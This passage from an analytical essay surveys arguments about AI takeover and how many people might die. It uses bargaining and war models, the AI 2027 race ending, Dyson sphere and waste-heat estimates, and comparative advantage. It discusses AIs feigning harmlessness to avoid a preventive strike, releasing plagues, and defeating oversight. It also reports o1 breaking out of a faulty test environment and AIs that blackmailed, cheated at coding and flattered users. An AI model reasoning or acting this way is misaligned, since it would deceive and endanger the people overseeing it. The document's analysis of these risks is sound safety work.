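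The AI was also better at getting people to give away small amounts of money. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and an AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.

The AI's effect on policy views mostly faded, which is less encouraging for an AI that wanted lasting approval. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and a second round of giving showed no detectable effect on donations. Even immediately after the conversation, more than half of the opponents hadn't come round. A view on a policy proposal is surely easier to change than a wish to live free of a ruler who might kill you.

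However, these experiments were single conversations between strangers, and people could check the claims elsewhere afterwards. The researchers leave repeated conversations to future work. An AI in control of the news, the schools and everyone's personal assistant could repeat its message every day and block competing ones. The experiments make it more plausible that an AI could win people over during its rise to power, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could keep a whole population devoted.

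AI researcher Yann LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant that is at least as smart as any AI trying to persuade them and that blocks manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs this view from a podcast interview. Such protection might work while users control their assistants, but after a takeover, the AI in power could control the assistants instead.

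### Refusers and side effects

Even if 99.9% of eight billion people submitted, eight million would refuse. Whether they could start a war would depend more on their capabilities than their numbers. Fifty engineers with a data centre, who could try to build a rival AI, might trouble a superintelligence more than eight million farmers with rifles. Some people who seemed to submit might also be waiting for a chance to resist, and an AI can't read people's intentions perfectly.

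This objection weakens the claim but doesn't defeat it. If most people cooperated, the AI could concentrate on the few who didn't, and some of its subjects would probably help to find them. It might then kill fifty engineers, for example, rather than everyone. But cooperation would protect people only if the AI could tell the two groups apart and thought it worth the trouble. If it thought releasing a plague was safer than searching for the people who resisted, those who had submitted would die as well.

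Side effects are a more serious problem for the idea that submission would keep people safe. If an AI's industry made the Earth too hot to live on, it would kill loyal subjects and rebels alike. An AI could also cause mass death without breaking any law. In an online discussion that included the commenter loic, one participant objected mainly to AIs seizing power suddenly by unlawful or violent means, and much less to AIs gaining it gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade. Another participant asked what would happen if AIs lawfully bought up farmland for other uses and large numbers of people could no longer provide for themselves. People who had never sold anything could starve even if every sale was voluntary.

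People who had accepted an AI's rule might turn against it if its industry threatened to boil the oceans. Levin, who disagrees with Greenblatt about how many people would die, argues that people who saw this coming would mount a desperate resistance, which would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or provoke it into exterminating them. This argument assumes that people could see the danger in time and fight back, but people who depended on the AI for their news and food might be unable to do either. If Levin is right, though, even an AI that had ruled peacefully for years and never wanted a war could end up in one once its industry began to threaten people's lives.

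## Killing to win or keep control: resistance, war and rival AIs

An AI that meets resistance can fight people or make a deal with them. War harms both sides, and most disputes between states end without one. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon published a model of why states sometimes fight anyway, and *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein 2025) applies it to people and AIs. Goldstein considers AIs of roughly human ability that want different things from people and can anticipate what people will do. They needn't form a single system or a state, since most wars today are civil wars.

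Goldstein's argument mainly concerns the time before either side has won. That period matters because a takeover could be a war that kills billions, and because an AI that won narrowly might expect to have to fight again.

### What each side would accept

Suppose an AI and humanity both want a pot of resources worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The AI would win with probability *p*. Fighting would reduce the AI's payoff by *a* and humans' payoff by *h*, whoever won. On average, the AI would get *p* − *a* from a war and humans would get 1 − *p* − *h*. So the AI prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *a*, and humans prefer peace if the AI's share is smaller than *p* + *h*. The divisions between these limits are the bargaining range. As long as the two sides agree on the odds, there is some division that both prefer to war. In Goldstein's model, war destroys a percentage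 of the pot instead of taking a fixed amount from each side, but the reasoning is the same.

If the AI has a 70% chance of winning and war reduces what each side gets by 0.1, the AI expects 0.6 from fighting and humans expect 0.2. Both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8. An even split wouldn't prevent a war, because it would give the AI only 0.5, less than it expects from fighting.

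A stronger AI might still prefer a deal, but people would get much less from it. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning everything at stake, and its losses from war would equal only 0.1% of that total. It would expect to end up with 98.9% by fighting, so it would accept a deal only if humans kept no more than 1.1%.

Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AIs that are far stronger than people. He compares that case to humans stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by getting its way. The largest share humans can keep is 1 − *p* + *a*, which shrinks to zero as the AI's chance of victory, *p*, approaches 1 and its losses from fighting, *a*, approach zero. At that point the AI gains nothing by offering people a deal, and what it does with them depends on its other motives.

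### Why they might fight anyway

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, humans think the AI's chance is 50%, and each side would again lose 0.1 from fighting. The AI won't accept less than 0.8 and humans won't accept less than 0.4. That adds up to 1.2, and there is only 1 to share, so no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever both sides are optimistic and their estimates differ by more than their combined losses from fighting.

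Goldstein thinks information failures of this kind are especially likely between people and AIs. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of military victory. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and researchers understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions. The weapons would be unfamiliar too, since a virus that devastated people would do nothing directly to software. Some people might think of AIs as docile tools, fail to realise there was anyone to bargain with, and put their own chance of winning at 100%. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff, and bluffing is easier when neither can measure the other's strength.

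An AI could correct some of these errors by showing what it can do. But a convincing demonstration might do a lot of damage and could help people prepare. If an AI shut down a country's power grid for an hour to prove that it could, engineers would learn what to fix.

Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 1 a year for five years. The winner of a war would keep all the resources from then on, and each side would suffer a one-time loss of 0.1 from fighting. This year the odds are even, but from next year the AI would have a 95% chance of winning. If humans fight now, they can expect half of 5, minus 0.1, which is 2.4. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this year. Next year the AI could expect 95% of the remaining 4, minus 0.1, from a war. That is 3.7, so it would leave humans no more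 than 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to humans, and they do better by attacking now.

Both sides would prefer an even split for all five years, worth 2.5 to each, to fighting now. The AI could promise this, but next year it would have no reason to keep its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. This problem also gives the AI a reason to strike first if it expects people to attack. With the same losses from fighting, a smaller shift in power could still allow a peaceful deal, as long as the AI's chance of winning rose no higher than 67.5%.

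Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state using force to prevent a shift in power. He expects AI to bring large shifts because developers keep adding computing power and data, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up the development of better AIs. Fearon's later work suggests that rational states can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, so sudden jumps are the greater danger. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. For example, letting people keep an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken people.

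The argument for a preventive attack by humans assumes that they can foresee the AI's growing power and act together, but they might do neither. The AI in the example can expect at least 3.7 if people stay peaceful, compared with 2.4 from fighting now, so it would do best to seem harmless for another year. An AI that could persuade people to accept its growing power might avoid a war, though people would be worse off because they missed their chance to resist.

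People might also start a war for reasons that have little to do with their chances of winning. Goldstein suggests that leaders could blame AIs for unemployment and attack them as a distraction. Some scholars think Argentina's government started the 1982 Falklands War as a similar distraction. AIs might make military decisions so quickly that people had to respond in a hurry, which would make mistakes more likely.

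### Whether a war would stay limited

A war between people and AIs would not necessarily kill most of humanity. Armies often hold back from using their worst weapons or attacking cities because each side hopes the other will hold back too. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

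The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies settle on such limits through focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. A coastline is a more natural place to stop than a point halfway across a plain, and using no poison gas is a simpler rule than using a little. These limits often work because both sides have something similar to protect. A country that bombs its enemy's cities, for example, can expect its own to be bombed.

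Many of these focal points might be missing between people and AIs. An AI might have no civilians whom people could spare in return for the safety of their own. It wouldn't fear a plague, so it would gain little from a mutual ban on biological weapons. If its data centres were inside human cities, people might be unable to attack it without killing the residents. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to fight over. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's old proposal to publish price lists for acts of war. In the AI version, each human city might correspond to a particular cluster of computers.

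Of Goldstein's three causes of war, missing focal points most directly affect how many people would die. Misjudged odds and shifting power could start a war, but without focal points the AI might have no reason to rule out plagues, and the war could kill billions. People could still threaten the AI's computers and power supply, which might deter it while it depended on them. The threat would be less likely to deter an AI with many copies in places people couldn't reach.

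### Attack or ignore

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reach a bleaker conclusion using a simpler game. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, let each side either attack the other or ignore it. An attack is any attempt to disempower the other side permanently. People might shut the AI down or retrain it, and the AI might use drones or a plague, but total surveillance would count too. They give these payoffs:

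| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5,000 and ignoring it yields 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 and doing nothing yields 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, yet both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 by leaving each other alone.

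Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attack is very valuable, that fighting destroys resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that mutual attacks do the most damage. They acknowledge that other reasonable assumptions would produce a different game. Because an attack needn't be lethal, the game gives a better reason to expect a struggle for control than mass killing.

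The two authors doubt that threatening AIs with punishment would resolve this dilemma. A misaligned AI already expects people to shut it down if they can, so threatening to do it adds no deterrent. Giving AIs a right not to be switched off or reprogrammed might help in some cases. People could force an AI to work for them but treat it just well enough that it preferred obeying to fighting. In the authors' example, an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500.

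This arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it would need and still gain more by exploiting it than by ignoring it. The AI also has reason to doubt their promise, because they would be richer if they broke it. People would be in more danger if they later became kinder and let the AI do as it liked, because it would again gain most by attacking them.

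Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, which corporations already have. They hope this would lead to many ordinary deals, in which people might supply computing power and an AI might supply a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. A court could not enforce a peace treaty in which an AI promised not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue if the AI broke it. Together, the ordinary deals would make peace more valuable than conquest.

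Suppose trade doubled the value of peace in the table to 6,000 for each side. An AI would then do worse by attacking a peaceful humanity, because an attack would still be worth only 5,000. It would attack if it expected people to attack first, so peace would still require some trust, but it would be stable once both sides had that trust.

The proposal depends on people having something to sell and on courts that can enforce a contract against an AI. An AI that had taken over would control the courts, and people would be the ones who needed rights. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which would run some risk in a war with humans. They set aside AIs that could easily destroy people and might need nothing from them. Their proposal could make a takeover less likely, but it would offer little protection after one.

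### What a settlement would be worth

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is more hopeful about negotiation. He argues that an AI whose goals differed from ours would be more likely to settle than to exterminate us, because conflict usually leaves both sides worse off than a compromise would. Rational parties go to war mainly when they are unsure of each other's strength, can't commit to a deal, or want something they can't divide, such as Jerusalem. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AIs, though he doesn't rule out extermination.

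He is probably right that the two sides could divide most of what they wanted, but committing to a division is harder. If the AI's chance of winning rose from 70% to 99% and its war costs fell as in the earlier examples, the largest share people could hold would fall from 0.4 to 0.011. An AI might therefore sign a generous treaty in good faith and later have no reason to honour it.

Even an AI that kept its word might not offer much. If it were certain to win, it would have no selfish reason to give people more than it would lose by exterminating them. If it had a 99% chance of winning, people could hold out for slightly more, but still for no more than 1.1% of what was at stake. If that were all the land on Earth, their share would hold about two billion people at the population density of Bangladesh. The other six billion would have nowhere to live, even under a deal that both sides preferred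 to war.

If the resources being divided also included the rest of the solar system, 1.1% might be plenty. But people need food and shelter now, and an AI trying to grow quickly might value the land and energy they depend on most in its early years.

People could try to deter an attack by threatening to destroy things the AI wanted. For example, they might rig power stations and chip factories to blow up automatically if an attack began. This could also help with the commitment problem, since the AI would lose those facilities if it broke its promise. But it would give the AI a strong reason to find and disable the explosives, which would get easier as it grew more capable. A settlement could prevent extermination without giving everyone enough to live on, and people might have no way of improving its terms.

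### The fear of a rival superintelligence

After a takeover, people might be unable to fight the AI but still able to build something that could. Soares argues that people who had just made one superintelligence could make another if left alone. The new system might have different goals and be strong enough to pursue them. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to build everything to withstand whatever they came up with next, or to monitor people who would try to evade it.

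Shulman replied in the discussion that monitoring people would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person, and running them wouldn't take much energy compared with what that person's body uses. The same machines could also maintain people's homes and equipment. A trillionth of the Sun's output would provide about 48 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, several hundred times what a human body uses. Christiano similarly thought that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of any serious trouble from people.

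These estimates don't show that an AI with no concern for people would leave them alive. Guarding people would take some resources, however few, so the AI would still save a little by killing everyone if it could do so with little effort and risk. But the saving would be so small that even a weak reason to keep people alive could outweigh it.

Soares's argument is stronger soon after a takeover than later. At first the AI would have something like today's power stations and factories, not a large part of the Sun's output, so policing eight billion people would take a far larger share of its resources. It might also be unsure how many hidden data centres there were.

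But an AI could stop people from building a rival without killing most of them. They would probably need a lot of advanced hardware to build a superintelligence, and few factories can make the best chips, so the AI could seize those factories and the largest data centres. The danger would be greater if people had found a way to build powerful AI on ordinary computers, because then almost anyone might be a threat.

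### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

A less powerful AI may have more reason to kill people than a more powerful one, even though it would be less able to. Once there are enough robots to replace human workers, an AI only slightly ahead of humanity is still vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that killing people with an engineered virus at that point would greatly simplify the rest of the AI's plan, because it would no longer have to predict what they would do.

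Suppose such an AI has a 90% chance of keeping control if it spares people and a 97% chance if it releases the virus. Only an AI that cared a good deal about human lives would give up those seven percentage points. An overwhelmingly powerful AI might already have a 99.9999999% chance of keeping control, so it could gain almost nothing by killing people. Even a very slight preference for letting them live might be enough for it to spare them.

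The commenter concluded that people seem most likely to survive the takeover itself if one AI becomes so powerful so quickly that they never pose a threat to it. Gradual progress could mean a longer period in which AIs are strong enough to kill billions of people but people can still threaten them. Many people hope for gradual progress because it would also give them more time to notice problems and respond.

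Greenblatt agrees that more people would probably die if the AIs were less powerful. But restraint can also be useful, as it is in many coups, so he thinks the takeover itself could kill almost nobody or a majority of humanity. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic. Some could also kill many people in failed takeover attempts.

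Christiano adds that a weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down. None of these motives obviously requires killing everyone, but a weapon that spread on its own might also reach people who posed no threat.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is one of the best-known stories of an AI killing humanity. In it, an American company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AIs while competing with China. In one of its two endings, called the race ending, the United States finds signs of misalignment but doesn't slow down, because it is afraid of losing its lead.

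The American and Chinese AIs eventually make a deal and design a joint successor, Consensus-1. People believe that it will serve humanity, but it serves the goals of the AIs that designed it. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle, and it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons infect almost everyone before people realise what is happening.

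The AIs in the scenario gain control mainly by being useful and waiting. By the time Consensus-1 uses a weapon of war, it has little left to win, which is why Greenblatt thinks the killing barely helped the takeover. Consensus-1 kills people because it wants the space they occupy and doesn't care enough about them to build elsewhere. The scenario is therefore a poor example of an AI that must kill to win, though it does show how easily an AI might kill people once it had won.

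Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the biological attack would work so well. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives the attacker technology far beyond today's without letting the defenders make similar progress. By 2030 people might also have much better ways to detect and stop diseases, and AIs of their own to help.

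Daniel Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending, humanity never learns how to make AIs loyal, so any advanced defences would come from AIs on the attacker's side. This is a good answer within the story, because a vaccine factory run by Consensus-1 would give people little protection. Buterin's objection is stronger if some capable AIs are still loyal to people, or if the misaligned ones don't trust each other.

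The original scenario has one clear leader in the American AI race. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two strong competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain as 2027 begins. If the race is that close, no single AI may be able to take over without dealing with the others.

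### War between AIs

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Even AIs that weren't hostile to people might destroy people's surroundings or take their resources because they needed to grow quickly to defeat each other.

Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to avoid ruining the land people live on. It would then have half as much industry as its rival and might lose everything. If it had no rival, the delay would reduce what it could eventually own by only a tiny fraction. So an AI that would willingly wait a month for people's sake might not risk it during a war. It might also seize power stations and farmland for fear that the other AI would take them first.

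A small concern for humans therefore protects them much less when AIs are at war. Greenblatt says such a concern might not be enough in an industrial race if the AIs can't coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial part of each one's resources. An AI that was winning the race easily might still have the resources to spare people.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Other participants in the discussion thought a single AI was unlikely to be in charge. One expected rival AIs to cooperate against people even if they later fell out, and compared them to colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else.

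Fearon's model also applies to conflict between AIs. War would destroy resources they could share, so they too have reason to make a deal. They might reach one more easily than people and AIs could with each other, particularly if they could inspect each other's code or build a joint successor to carry out the agreement, as they do in *AI 2027*. But an AI that expected its rival to pull ahead next month would have the same reason to attack now as the humans in the five-year example.

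A deal between AIs wouldn't necessarily help people. As one commenter pointed out, the AIs could agree on how to split the universe without including humanity in the negotiations. Still, a deal would let them stop racing. If even one of them wanted people to live, it could ask the others to accept the same one-month delay, so that none of them would fall behind.

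## Killing through indifference: what an expanding industry would do to people

An AI with no rivals left and nothing to fear from people could still kill them by using the planet for something else. Soares makes the best-known case for expecting this in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He relies on four premises:

1. The AI gives no weight to human life.
2. More resources would always serve its goals a little better.
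3. People and other living things hold useful resources, or are in the way of them.
4. The AI can take these resources for less than they are worth to it.

If all four are true, the AI takes the resources and people die, although it never aimed to kill anyone.

A common objection is that Earth is tiny and the AI could get far more from the Sun or the asteroids. Soares replies that the AI could use Earth as well. A landowner with a thousand forests still profits from felling the smallest one if its timber sells for more than the felling costs. By the same reasoning, an AI would gain from harvesting Earth's living things if they hold more energy than it would spend extracting it.

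The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, that the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it cared even slightly, it would have to weigh their deaths against the gain, and it might leave the smallest forest standing. Soares stresses that the argument covers only a completely indifferent AI. Christiano thinks people are more likely to die in a conflict, or because an AI has preferences that happen to clash with human survival.

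### Land, metal and living matter

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, according to *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* (Lindsey, 2009). That comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over the whole planet. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. People therefore use about one six-thousandth as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun.

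Suppose an AI's industry started at that level, kept doubling, and ran on solar panels that turned a fifth of the absorbed sunlight into electricity. After seven doublings, the panels would cover a tenth of Earth's surface, an area equal to about a third of its land. After nine, they would need more land than Earth has. People would run short of food well before that, because solar panels and crops both do best on flat, sunny ground.

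An AI could also want the materials in what people have built. Cities contain a lot of refined steel and copper, and an indifferent AI would compare the effort of collecting them with the effort of mining ore. If it later dismantled the whole planet, nobody could live on what was left. One commenter under Yudkowsky's sunlight essay pointed out that oxygen, food and shelter would then take a lot of resources to make, and that the AI would have to supply them deliberately.

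Human bodies are a much less attractive resource, despite Yudkowsky's line that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. All living people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, which is very little compared with the Earth's crust. Another commenter doubted that anyone could build the extremely efficient nanotechnology needed to use human bodies this way. That doubt is reasonable, but an AI could build over wheat fields without such technology.

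Soares adds that living things contain a lot of energy. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight does in a day, but says he hasn't done the calculation for years. If this were true of the whole Earth, including the oceans, the biosphere would hold about 10²³ joules. That is about 170 years of human energy use at the present rate, but the Sun emits as much in less than a thousandth of a second. Living matter would therefore be useful fuel for an AI that had only today's industry, but almost worthless once it had collectors around the Sun. Even before then, the AI might prefer coal and uranium, which are easier to gather.

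Soares thinks a small boost would still be worth having. The universe is expanding, and every year some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible could reach a few more by starting slightly sooner.

### Collectors around the Sun

An AI that wanted far more energy than reaches Earth would have to collect it in space. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere. Soares expects that Earth would freeze over if an AI built one around the Sun.

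An AI that built solar collectors around the Sun would be more certain to darken Earth than to cool it. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) points out that collectors that use their energy on the spot, for computing or anything else, must eventually radiate it as heat. If they orbited between Earth and the Sun, Earth could receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared radiation. Crops can't grow in infrared, so people would starve even if Earth stayed warm. Yudkowsky allows for this when he writes about sunlight being turned into infrared. Earth would freeze if the AI sent the energy elsewhere or took the Sun apart.

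Collectors farther out could make Earth too hot, because they would radiate heat back towards it. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive only if a sphere of collectors lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would get warmer. A complete swarm near Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140°C, according to Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?*. But Peters describes a partial sphere, at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun, that would collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. It would supply about 800 billion times as much energy as people use today.

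An AI could therefore collect an enormous amount of energy and leave Earth livable, but an indifferent one would have no reason to choose that design. Peters's partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each panel would catch about 30 times as much light, so the AI could collect the same amount of sunlight with far less material, although the panels would run hotter. An AI that gave people no weight wouldn't leave a gap in a complete sphere for Earth's sunlight, even though the gap would reduce the energy collected by less than a billionth.

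### Waste heat

Heat from industry on Earth could kill people long before an AI had built anything around the Sun. Christiano considers a climate ruined by rapid industrial growth more plausible than a Dyson sphere and much more important.

Nearly all the energy that machines use, whether to make steel or run calculations, ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. So if waste heat equals a fraction *f* of the sunlight Earth absorbs, Earth's temperature must rise by a factor of (1 + *f*)^¼ before the planet loses heat as fast as it gains it.

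NASA gives Earth's temperature as seen from space as about −20 °C, and Lindsey's 240 watts per square metre implies a similar figure, 255 K (−18 °C). Waste heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight would raise this temperature by about 6 K, and waste heat equal to all the absorbed sunlight would raise it by about 48 K. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, apply the same law to the average surface temperature, which the greenhouse effect keeps at about 288 K, and get increases of 7 K and 54 K.

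Balbi and Lingam collect three thresholds from earlier research. Their formula gives the amount of waste heat that would reach each one, and the Energy Institute's figure for 2025 gives the number of doublings it would take to get there:

| Warming | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | What might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 9% | 9.1 | Biodiversity collapses worldwide |
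| 12 K | 18% | 10.2 | Large areas become too hot for people and most other mammals |
| 42 K | 72% | 12.2 | Earth starts to lose its oceans |

Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, it doubles every 35 years and would reach the first threshold in about 320 years. If an AI's industry doubled its energy use every year instead, it would reach that threshold in nine years and the threshold for losing the oceans three years later. Nobody knows how fast such an industry would grow, but exponential growth leaves little time between the first serious damage and the most severe.

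Balbi and Lingam use a very simple climate model. For an extra 1.2 watts per square metre, it predicts 0.36 K of warming, while detailed simulations of industrial regions predict 0.44 to 0.54 K. Balbi and Lingam think the model probably underestimates the warming, because it also ignores changes in the atmosphere. But it gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle. The oceans take years to warm, so a fast-growing industry would pass each threshold before people felt the full effect.

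How much an industry heats the Earth also depends on its energy source. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and they add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels would add about 30% as much heat as reactors that supplied the same power. Covering the entire planet with them would warm it by about 27 K, but it would also leave no land for growing food. A solar-powered industry would therefore probably starve people before it overheated them, while with nuclear power the heat might kill them first.

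Engines run less efficiently in warmer surroundings, but this would give the AI little reason to keep Earth cool. A heat engine running at 900 K could turn at most 68% of its heat into work on today's Earth, and 63% on an Earth 42 K hotter. This loss is too small to hold back an industry that is still doubling. A better reason for hope is that space has more room to get rid of heat, so an ambitious AI would want to move most of its industry there. But it would have to build the first rockets and factories on Earth, and it might do a great deal of damage before it left.

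### Whether the AI would ever have enough

If the AI needed only a few power stations, none of this would happen, even if it cared nothing for people. The second premise, that more resources always help, therefore needs its own argument.

Yudkowsky argues that developers will keep training AIs to be relentless because relentless AIs solve harder problems. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a security exercise that required breaking into a program to retrieve hidden text. A fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found that it could control the system running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

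According to Yudkowsky, OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught it to notice mistakes, back up and try something else. Companies hope to sell AIs that can cure cancer, and an easygoing system won't find a cure. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call the project a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on.

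But a system can pursue a goal persistently without seeking anything beyond it. The o1 model got the text in an unusual way, but its task was over once it had it. Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, competes for every pawn but doesn't try to acquire more computers or play more games. Both systems pursue a goal with a definite end. They are evidence that training can produce persistence, which is only part of what the second premise needs.

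Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why an AI might always want more resources. First, training might leave it with a hundred different wants. Even if a single building could satisfy ninety-nine of them, if the last was for as much computing as possible, the AI would always have a use for more energy. Second, he thinks confining a goal to a limited place, time or amount of effort takes extra machinery, so training is more likely to produce goals without such limits. This is plausible, though one of the other ninety-nine wants might be for something that unlimited industry would destroy.

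The second concerns satisficers, agents that accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky points out that building a maximiser, an agent that does look for the best plan, may itself be a good enough plan. A very lazy person who could create tireless servants might find that the easiest way to get anything done, and the servants would keep working after the person had stopped caring.

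This shows that a satisficer could build a maximiser, but not that it would. Many other plans would also be good enough, and some are easier. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* raised a different objection. An AI with messy, humanlike scruples would build successors that respected those scruples, even if they achieved less as a result, just as a lazy person who disliked cruelty wouldn't choose cruel servants. The objection assumes that the first AI has such scruples and is competent enough to pass them on, and people have not found it easy to do this with their own AIs.

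A goal can also be limited in one respect and unlimited in another. An AI that wanted one museum to survive might need very little. But if it wanted the highest possible chance that the museum would survive for ever, it could always add another layer of defence, and might end up using the whole Earth to protect the building. An AI content with a 99.9% chance over the next thousand years could stop much sooner.

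An AI's impatience could make people safer or put them in more danger. An AI that cared only about the next hour would have no time to build an industry. But Christiano lists impatience among the reasons an AI might kill people, because an impatient AI wouldn't want to delay its expansion for their sake. If it valued everything 1% less for each day it had to wait, a month's delay would make what it wanted worth 26% less to it. People might be in most danger from an AI that was patient enough to build factories but would still mind a delay.

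An AI that disliked change would be safer to live under. If it counted every felled forest and demolished city as a loss, it would build only where the benefit was large. It might still seize power, for instance to stop people from changing the world, and it would then strictly limit what they could build.

Barnett and colleagues dispute an earlier step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training will give AIs alien goals that no one can predict from what the developers intended, just as no one could have predicted from evolution that people would like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues conclude instead that "you do get what you train for." They argue that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They compare training to bringing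 up a child, who will very probably condemn lending money at interest if raised in a culture where everyone condemns it.

They also examine the evidence for alien drives in the book's online appendix, which includes AIs that resorted to blackmail, cheated at coding tasks and flattered their users. They note that people do all these things, so the examples fit humanlike drives better than alien ones. More generally, they complain that the book's theory makes no predictions that anyone could test on current systems.

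If they are right, complete indifference is less likely, because an AI that had absorbed human values would probably care somewhat about people. Their criticism weakens the premise about appetite much less. Humans themselves have spread over most of the planet's usable land, and Yudkowsky observes that although many individuals are content with little, the species as a whole has never stopped looking for more. An AI that has seized the world is misaligned by definition, but it might still be humanlike, since humans also seize power.

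### Whether people could earn their keep

Even an AI that didn't care about people might keep them if they were useful. Some people argue from economics that humans will always have something to trade, however capable AIs become. They rely on the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo introduced in the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries:

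| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes everything itself, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, so hot dogs are its comparative advantage.

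Suppose they trade at two buns per hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both, Sylvania would still gain just as much from trading at this rate.

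The calculation assumes the Sylvanians will still be there and still have their land. Suppose Freedonia's machines could make 3,000 hot dogs and 3,000 buns a day if they had Sylvania's fields. Both countries do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but Freedonia would gain most by conquering Sylvania, because trade saves it only an hour of work and conquest would give it 3,000 dinners a day.

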